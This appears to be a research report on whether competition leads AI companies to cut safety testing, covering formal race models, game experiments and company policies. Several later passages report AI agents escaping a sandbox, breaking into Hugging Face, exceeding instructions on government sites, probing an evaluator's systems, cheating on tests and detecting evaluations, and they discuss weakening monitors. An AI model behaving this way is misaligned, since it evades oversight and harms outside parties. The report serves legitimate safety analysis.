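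The firms earn less by testing because each may miss the fault and then release an unsafe system in the second period, whereas an early release by one of them would have revealed the fault to both. Testing by both firms may still be better for the public. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm from a safe system, society does better with both firms testing once the harm from an unsafe system exceeds 16.

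Whether competition leads firms to race or to wait for each other depends partly on how risky the technology is. Choi and colleagues consider a case where an unsafe release costs a firm one period's profit, both periods count equally, and firms avoid races that start only because each fears the other will release. If the chance of a fault is 60%, firms can race only if the first mover keeps more than 75% of the market. If it keeps less, they may wait for each other. Once the chance of a fault exceeds about 73%, neither firm releases early, with or without competition.

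This pattern suggests that competition distorts decisions most when the danger is moderate, because a firm that expects its own system to fail gains nothing from being first. The 73% applies only to that low liability, and a liability of 5 would make firms cautious at much lower levels of risk. A more powerful test can make a race either more or less likely.

### The size of the lead and the number of rivals

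*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes a formal argument that rivalry reduces safety. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

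How much a team dislikes losing also matters. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, written *e*. A team with an *e* of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams with abilities spread evenly between 0 and *m*, and no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/*m*. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an additional risk of ε. The team stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

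*s* = *m*/(*en*)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With *m* = 1 and the highest enmity, two teams choose *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it rises to 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk completely with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

The result changes if the teams know each other's abilities. The leader can then take some precautions, but if it takes too many, the second team will cut its own safety to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, *e*, up to complete safety. At the highest enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. Because close races are common, two teams with this much enmity cause a disaster 67% of the time on average, instead of 50%. The extra information makes this race more dangerous, but when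 enmity is low and ability matters little, sharing it can be safer than each team knowing only its own ability.

This model fits a race with one decisive winner. AI companies have so far released one system after another, and a company that loses one round can win the next. If they expect that to continue, they have less reason to give up safety for any single release than the teams in the model do. Today, the model would best fit a company that believes its next release will put it permanently ahead.

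Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that hold this kind of belief in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between building AGI faster and making it safer. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

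Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $100 billion, and that the firm that wins the race to build it gains $20 billion if there is no catastrophe. A firm that could decide alone whether anyone built AGI would refuse, because building it has an expected value of −$16 billion. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the firm expects to lose $30 billion by staying out. Joining the race with an even chance of winning reduces the expected loss to $23 billion, assuming that joining doesn't change the risk.

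In the model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that tests can avoid paying for an unsafe system, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a catastrophe harms even a careful firm. The first model better describes lawsuits and lost customers, while the second fits disasters that would affect the whole world. A company facing both kinds of risk might test thoroughly for faults that could get it sued while cutting work on dangers it thinks its rivals will create anyway.

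Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, extra money can make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on safety. Above that number, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Limiting access to computer chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only a few developers. The paper does not establish whether the AI industry is above or below the critical number. This would be hard to determine, because the answer depends on what each company thinks AGI is worth and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is.

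They also find that a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to slower, safer development, because its rivals then slow down too. The commitment has to be credible, since rivals have little reason to slow down if the firm could quietly drop its promise. The same logic may explain why racing AI companies also ask for regulation, since a rule for the whole industry would let each of them slow down without falling behind.

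### What a month of delay is worth

In these models, race pressure depends on how much a firm loses by releasing later. Nobody has measured this loss directly for AI, but how fast AI systems improve gives a rough idea of it. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, the group reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.2 points a month.

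Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a score of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A 5-point gain usually takes about four months. The EU's code of practice gives the example of an evaluation lasting 20 business days. If such an evaluation had delayed the release by its full length, the delay would have equalled a little over one point of progress, less than a quarter of the lead.

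The actual lead was much shorter. On 17 November, eight days after the release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic had released a month later, OpenAI would already have had a model about as capable on the market. The trend describes the best model available at any time, but a particular rival can catch up in a single release. This is a single case, but it shows why a developer might worry about even a few weeks' delay.

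How much race pressure a short lead creates depends on whether the customers it attracts stay after a rival catches up. If customers move to whichever model is best that week, being first for eight days earns a company little more than eight days of extra sales, and Choi and colleagues' *k* would be close to one half. If a hospital or bank signs a three-year contract during those eight days, the same lead could be worth a great deal. Capability scores don't measure whether customers stay, so to estimate *k*, researchers would need to know how many customers who joined during a brief lead remained after a rival caught up.

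## Do AI companies cut testing short because of rivals?

Competition from rivals probably leads AI companies to test less, at least sometimes, but nobody has measured how often or by how much. In an online experiment, people playing a race game took more risks after their rival did. Testers of OpenAI's models have blamed competition for short testing periods, and both OpenAI and Anthropic take competitors' behaviour into account in their safety policies. But both companies held back valuable models in 2026, and short testing periods can have causes largely unrelated to rivals.

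### A race game with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Unsafe also earned the player 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

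The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only winners could then suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the rules give these expected payoffs:

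| Choices over the race | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 each | 59 each | 59 each |
| One Unsafe once, the other always Safe | 109 and 9 | 103 and 9 | 99 and 9 |
| One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | 109 and 5 | 49 and 5 | 12 and 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 each | 27 each | 7 each |

Choosing Unsafe once is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. Even at the 90% maximum, that single choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so it is very tempting.

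Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. One possible reason is that a player who chooses Unsafe once loses only about 4 units of payoff from the higher maximum. Players' appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. The group with a 10% maximum, which the researchers added later, does seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often. One figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this result, but the regressions and discussion are consistent with it.

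The findings about rivals come from analyses the researchers had not planned. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time, that means 66%. But in the planned regression, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the comparable estimate was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent response may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

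The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was a step ahead had about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the boldest tend to be in front, which could hide a real effect of falling behind.

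Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of race pressure. Unsafe paid more per round even without the prize, so some people would presumably have chosen it if they were playing alone. Having another group play the same game without a rival would show how much more risk people take when they have one.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

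GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average but did not necessarily play like a person. Most models kept to a narrower range of strategies than people, who varied widely. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, whereas the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the researchers described the company's executive as someone who liked risk, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Adding more rivals had no consistent effect across models.

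A model may also choose moves without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, 685 questions about it. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. The researchers did not test the seven models they compared with people in this way, so those models may have understood the game much better. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Whether the story around the game changed Qwen's choices then depended on which letter meant Safe.

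The human experiment gives some reason to think that people respond to a rival's risk-taking, but we can infer little about companies from the size of the effect. A chief executive has lawyers, a board and a reputation to consider. In the game, a setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas much of the harm from a faulty AI system can fall on the public, which gives a company more reason to take the risk. The players also saw exactly what their rival had just done, while an AI company sees a competitor's release date and published test results but usually not which tests the competitor skipped.

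### Reports of shorter tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, citing eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), they had six months to review GPT-4 and discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some of those testing OpenAI's o3 model had less than a week before its expected release. If o3 needed as much testing time as GPT-4, a week was far too short.

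OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But the report also described tests that OpenAI had apparently left out. The company had committed to training special versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards uses such as making biological weapons. It had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. More efficient testing doesn't explain why the newer models were left out. OpenAI said there is no standard requirement for this kind of test.

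At least one tester, METR, had three weeks with o3 rather than days, The Decoder reported after the release. The six-month review of GPT-4 was also an unusual baseline. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the review must have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT had created a mass market for such models. The shorter tests came after competition had grown, but also after OpenAI had gained experience and better testing tools.

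The testers disagreed about the cause. Some said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Another, quoted by Outsource Accelerator, said of o3, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." Demand isn't strictly race pressure, since a company with no competitors would also lose sales by making customers wait. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because customers tired of waiting can go to a rival.

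In July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting much less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* doesn't give the number of testers or compare particular models, and the published evaluation windows are too few to confirm a trend. The article also reports that larger tests need more computing power and that several testers often have to share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use.

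Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that these problems arise because companies give outsiders access voluntarily. Testers have to stay on good terms with the company, so they can't easily demand another two weeks. This helps explain why a company can shorten outside testing with few consequences, but not why it would want to. The reason could be a competitor, impatient customers or a shortage of staff to support the testers.

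### Release dates after a rival's launch

The clearest evidence that rivals cause AI companies to test less would be a company that brought a release forward after a competitor's launch and dropped a planned safety test to do so. No public case shows both steps, but a few come close.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". But on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had already announced that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks, and outside safety researchers had finished testing it by then. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, so this release seems to have kept to its original date, even though Altman said that a rival had changed his plans.

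In December 2025, The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later that month in response to Google's Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the response to Google wasn't why the model came out that week. Even if The Verge was right, OpenAI could have gained the time by cutting work on features rather than safety tests.

The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 provides better evidence of pressure on the tests themselves. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* says that OpenAI reportedly planned the launch party before it knew whether the model had passed its safety tests. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests it chose the date with a rival in mind. A fixed launch date can do the same damage as deadlines for drug reviews.

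### What companies' own policies allow

Company safety policies provide more direct evidence that developers think about rivals when deciding how careful to be. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safety thresholds, in April 2025. Under the revised policy, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to

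- confirm that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards more protective.

The last two conditions limit how far OpenAI could loosen its rules, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If a rival's unprotected model already gives criminals a certain kind of help, OpenAI could argue that releasing a similar model adds little risk, and another company could then make the same argument about OpenAI's model. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may change.

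Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 version has no such general commitment. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

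Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument resembles the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a firm that stays out of the race still suffers the catastrophe.

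Under the policy, Anthropic will still delay in two situations, both involving future models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

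That leaves out the case that matters most for race pressure, in which a rival is close behind and careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause even then, but doesn't promise one. The condition of a clear lead may also be hard to meet, since in November 2026 OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's record-setting model within eight days.

These clauses show that both companies have planned for a rival's behaviour to affect their safeguards, but not that either has ever shortened a test for that reason. OpenAI's clause requires a public announcement, so its use would be easy to detect. However, a company could still cut a test from four weeks to two without invoking any clause.

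### Cases where companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, the company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

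Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, during which Anthropic gave up sales. Anthropic may have lost little by waiting, though. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) put the model about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. If rivals were following the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be well ahead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way, taking more precautions when its lead is bigger. The episode is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do with a rival a week behind.

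OpenAI held back work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026:

| When | What OpenAI held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | To secure its research systems and extend its monitoring |
| August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Astra might have critical hacking ability |
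| Late September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | To put additional safeguards in place |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

During a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and that it would expand testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI didn't publish the original release date, so the delay could have been shorter or longer than 25 days.

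The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is the most relevant to testing, because OpenAI had a newer model ready and its own researchers objected. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes a model more useful to customers, so OpenAI was holding back a model it could have sold.

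OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. The company has also acknowledged that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). However, it continued to benefit from AI internally. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour (Fortune, 2026).

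The pauses are evidence that competition doesn't always keep AI companies from slowing down. They are weaker evidence that competition has no effect, because OpenAI acted under unusual public pressure. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the September pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down. In Choi and colleagues' model, an event like this raises a firm's liability, and a high enough liability makes the firm test regardless of what its rivals do.

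The public record is also a poor guide to how often companies delay models for safety or cut tests short, so counting news stories would tell us very little. A company has good reason to announce a safety delay, while news of a shortened test usually comes from employees who risk their jobs by talking to reporters.

### Other reasons for a short test

Suppose outside testers now get one week with a model instead of four. At least five things could explain the change, and each would leave different evidence.

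| Explanation | What should also be true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | Windows shrink after a rival's launch, and companies drop planned tests | Testers' accounts and company policies, but no documented case of both |
| Automation | The same tests take fewer days and catch as much | OpenAI's reply in 2025 |
| Smaller updates | The shortest windows go to the models that changed least | Frequent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI |
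| Earlier testing | Total testing per model holds steady while the final window shrinks | OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 |
| Scarce compute | Testing shrinks when chips are short, whatever rivals do | Usage caps reported by testers |

Earlier testing is a poor explanation for the reports from 2025 and July 2026. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors only in November 2026. In July, Axios reported, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was still arguing that outsiders should test models during training. He would have had less reason to do so if this were already common. Companies may have moved more of their own tests earlier, but that wouldn't replace outside testing.

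Smaller updates are more plausible, because a developer that releases a modest improvement every two or three months can reuse much of the evidence from the previous model. But frequent releases can make each test shallower, even when no rival launches anything. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended this to six months because, according to its policy's change log, the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

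These explanations overlap with race pressure, which makes the causal claim harder to test. A company may release small updates every two months because its competitors do. It may be short of chips for testing because it has put nearly all of them into training the next model before a rival can. A researcher who compared only models with similar updates and similar computing budgets would therefore remove some of the effect of competition along with the effects of other causes. It would be better to estimate the total effect of a rival's launch first, and then how much of that effect came through each of these factors.

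To do this, researchers would need each model's planned and actual release dates, with the date of every change. They would also need to know when each group of testers got access, how many hours and how much computing power went into testing, and which planned tests were skipped. Faults found after release would help show whether β had fallen. If automation explains the shorter windows, tests should catch as many faults as before, whereas a company that had just cut its tests would find more faults after release.

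The timing of rivals' launches could then help identify the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company usually gives outside testers 15 days. A rival launches unexpectedly, and the company's next model gets 9 days. Over the same months, developers that don't compete with that rival go from 15 days to 13, perhaps because automation has improved. The company cut 6 days and the others cut 2, so the estimated effect of the rival's launch is 4 days. Most frontier developers compete with one another, so suitable comparison companies would be hard to find.

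There may also be too few releases. If evaluation windows have a standard deviation of σ days and a rival's launch shortens them by *d* days on average, a study with the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about

*n* = 15.7(σ/*d*)²

releases after a rival's launch, and as many again for comparison. With σ at 7 days, detecting a cut of 3 days would take about 85 releases in each group. Detecting a cut of a full week would take about 16. The few public figures on evaluation windows fall far short of that.

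A company's internal records could show, with much less data, whether it cut a particular test because of a rival. If the test was on the schedule the day before the rival's launch but had been removed by the day after, messages between the people who removed it would probably show why. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are best placed to look for such a case, if the companies let them see release schedules as well as models.

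## Can safety checks be made faster without missing more?

Evaluators can often finish sooner without weakening a test, mainly by starting before the model is finished and by reusing existing tests. Faster test runs save less time, because people still have to design the tests and interpret the results. Some questions have become harder to answer as models improve, and automation does little to help with those. Evaluators have published almost no measurements of how much time these methods save.

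### Why faster test runs save so little

A hypothetical evaluation takes 20 working days: 8 to design the tests, 6 to run them and 6 to interpret the results. If automation made the tests run ten times faster, running them would take 0.6 days and the evaluation would still take 14.6. Even if running them took no time, the evaluation would take 14 days.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

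1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Here *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 10, so the evaluation becomes only about 1.4 times faster.

What delays a release is the part of the work that comes after the model is finished:

| Change | Design | Runs | Interpretation | Days after the model is finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |
| Runs ten times faster | 8 | 0.6 | 6 | 14.6 |
| Design done on an earlier version | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
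| Both | 0 | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 |
| Both, with half the interpretation left until after release | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 3.6 |

Designing the tests early saves 8 days, compared with 5.4 for running them ten times faster, and it doesn't cut any of the evaluators' work. In the last row, the developer releases the model before anyone has finished interpreting the results, so some of the saving comes from knowing less at release.

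AI models can't yet take over the design of evaluations. METR asked models to design new ones, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they may struggle with the judgement calls needed to interpret results too. Those calls can matter a great deal, as METR found when it had to decide how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

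### Five ways to save time

Evaluators can automate test runs, run them in parallel, start on earlier versions of the model, reuse evidence from a previous model, or leave some checks until after release.

Much of the automation is already in place. METR now runs its time-horizon tests on Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, according to PulseAugur's *METR updates AI time horizon estimates with new tasks and infrastructure*. OpenAI uses auditing agents, AI systems that look for misbehaviour in other models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). There is no published figure for the time either saves.

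Automated grading can lower the test power, β, if it misses failures that a person would have noticed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a monitor to catch models cheating in its tests. Staff revised it several times and compared it with cases they had found by hand, but they still treat its counts as lower bounds. Letting a model help test itself creates another risk. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the software for their own evaluations, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model with aims its developer didn't intend could sabotage such tools.

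Automated runs also need supervision. In one UK AISI test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. After a more serious incident, in which AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test, the institute paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. It added real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). As models get better at hacking, these precautions could use up some of the time that automation saves.

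Running tests in parallel can save far more run time. If each of 200 tasks takes a model 6 hours (again an invented figure), the set takes 50 days one task at a time, but 6 hours on 200 copies of the model. β stays the same because the trials are the same. But the total computing cost doesn't fall, and outside testers often face usage caps. With a cap of 10 copies at once, the tests take 5 days.

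Starting safety tests on earlier versions of a model may catch more problems as well as save time. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. But further training can change how a model behaves, so evaluators have to repeat at least the most important tests on the final version. Fast runs are most useful for these repeat tests. Once the tests exist, running all of them again takes 0.6 days instead of 6.

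Evaluators who have already tested a previous model can reuse either the tests or the results. Reusing the tests saves most of the 8 days of design. Reusing the results saves only run time, and the amount depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose a safety claim needs 3,000 trials without a failure. If evaluators already have that many from the old model and count each as a third of a new one, they need 2,000 more. But the one-third weight is a guess, and if the latest training introduced a fault, the old trials could not have detected it.

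Lee and colleagues propose making this kind of reuse more systematic, with standard templates for safety cases and a registry of approved ones. Each claim would link to current test results, so a developer could see which evidence an update had made out of date. They illustrate this with an AI system that evaluates government tenders, but don't establish how many days the approach would save.

Leaving a check until after release removes its delay, but any fault then reaches users before the check can find it. People may also treat the check as less urgent once no release depends on it. METR measures many models after they are public. It explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may take some time to publish a result or may skip a model.

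Developers who check less before release depend more on monitoring, which seems to be getting weaker. Many monitors are language models that read an AI agent's actions and written reasoning and try to stop the agent before it does harm. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent were weakening. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

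### What Claude's software proofs cover

The largest time saving so far has been in verifying ordinary software rather than AI models. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had produced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) in a few weeks. Such proofs used to take experts years, according to the announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

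In fuzz testing, a test program feeds a library huge numbers of random or damaged inputs to see whether anything crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcomes of 239 such programs into mathematical properties. Each property requires the program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof covers every such input, which fuzzing could never do because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

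Using AI to write proofs can speed up formal verification without raising the miss rate, β. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Evaluators have no equivalent checker for deciding whether a chatbot's medical advice is harmless.

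The guarantees are narrow, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They apply only to the 239 test programs, compiled for one type of processor (RISC-V), and assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, and a library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude also patched bugs during the work and couldn't prove some programs safe.

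Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the saving, because the seL4 proofs cover much more. They show that the kernel does what its specification requires. In August 2026, the verification company Proofcraft (2026) finished proving that, on another type of processor, the kernel also stops applications from learning information without authorisation. The comparison also sets calendar time against labour. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's announcement had worked on the project full time for four weeks, they would have spent a little over one person-year on it.

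None of this shows that a language model behaves safely, because the proofs Claude wrote are about other programs. Nobody has an exact definition of "this model never deceives its user" that covers every conversation, so there is nothing comparable to prove about a model. Proofs could help more with the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model during tests. OpenAI's models escaped from one before they broke into Hugging Face.

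Even for ordinary software, people have to state what the program should do. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines describe the right thing, so humans guided the writing of the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification, but their argument is consistent with the 20-day example, where faster runs left design and interpretation as the slow steps.

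### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators starting afresh with each model must agree terms, arrange secure access and learn how the developer's systems work. With embedded assessment, they could do most of this once. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines this as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power and banking. If the assessment is also continuous, evaluators can follow changes as they happen and check whether fixes still work, instead of starting again before each release.

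Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and extra investigations after serious incidents. They expect this to speed up incident response because the evaluators would already have access and know the systems, but their main aim is better scrutiny of how developers use AI internally. They accept that the assessments take up staff time and may slow other work, so it is unclear how much sooner a model would reach the public.

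Two pilots in 2026 show some of what evaluators can do this way. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. This investigation was fast partly because the evaluators accepted weaker evidence.

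Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices using its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

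METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, used a high level of access to assess how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and list what it had to leave out, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Deeper access therefore gave METR more evidence, but everyone else had to rely more heavily on METR's judgement.

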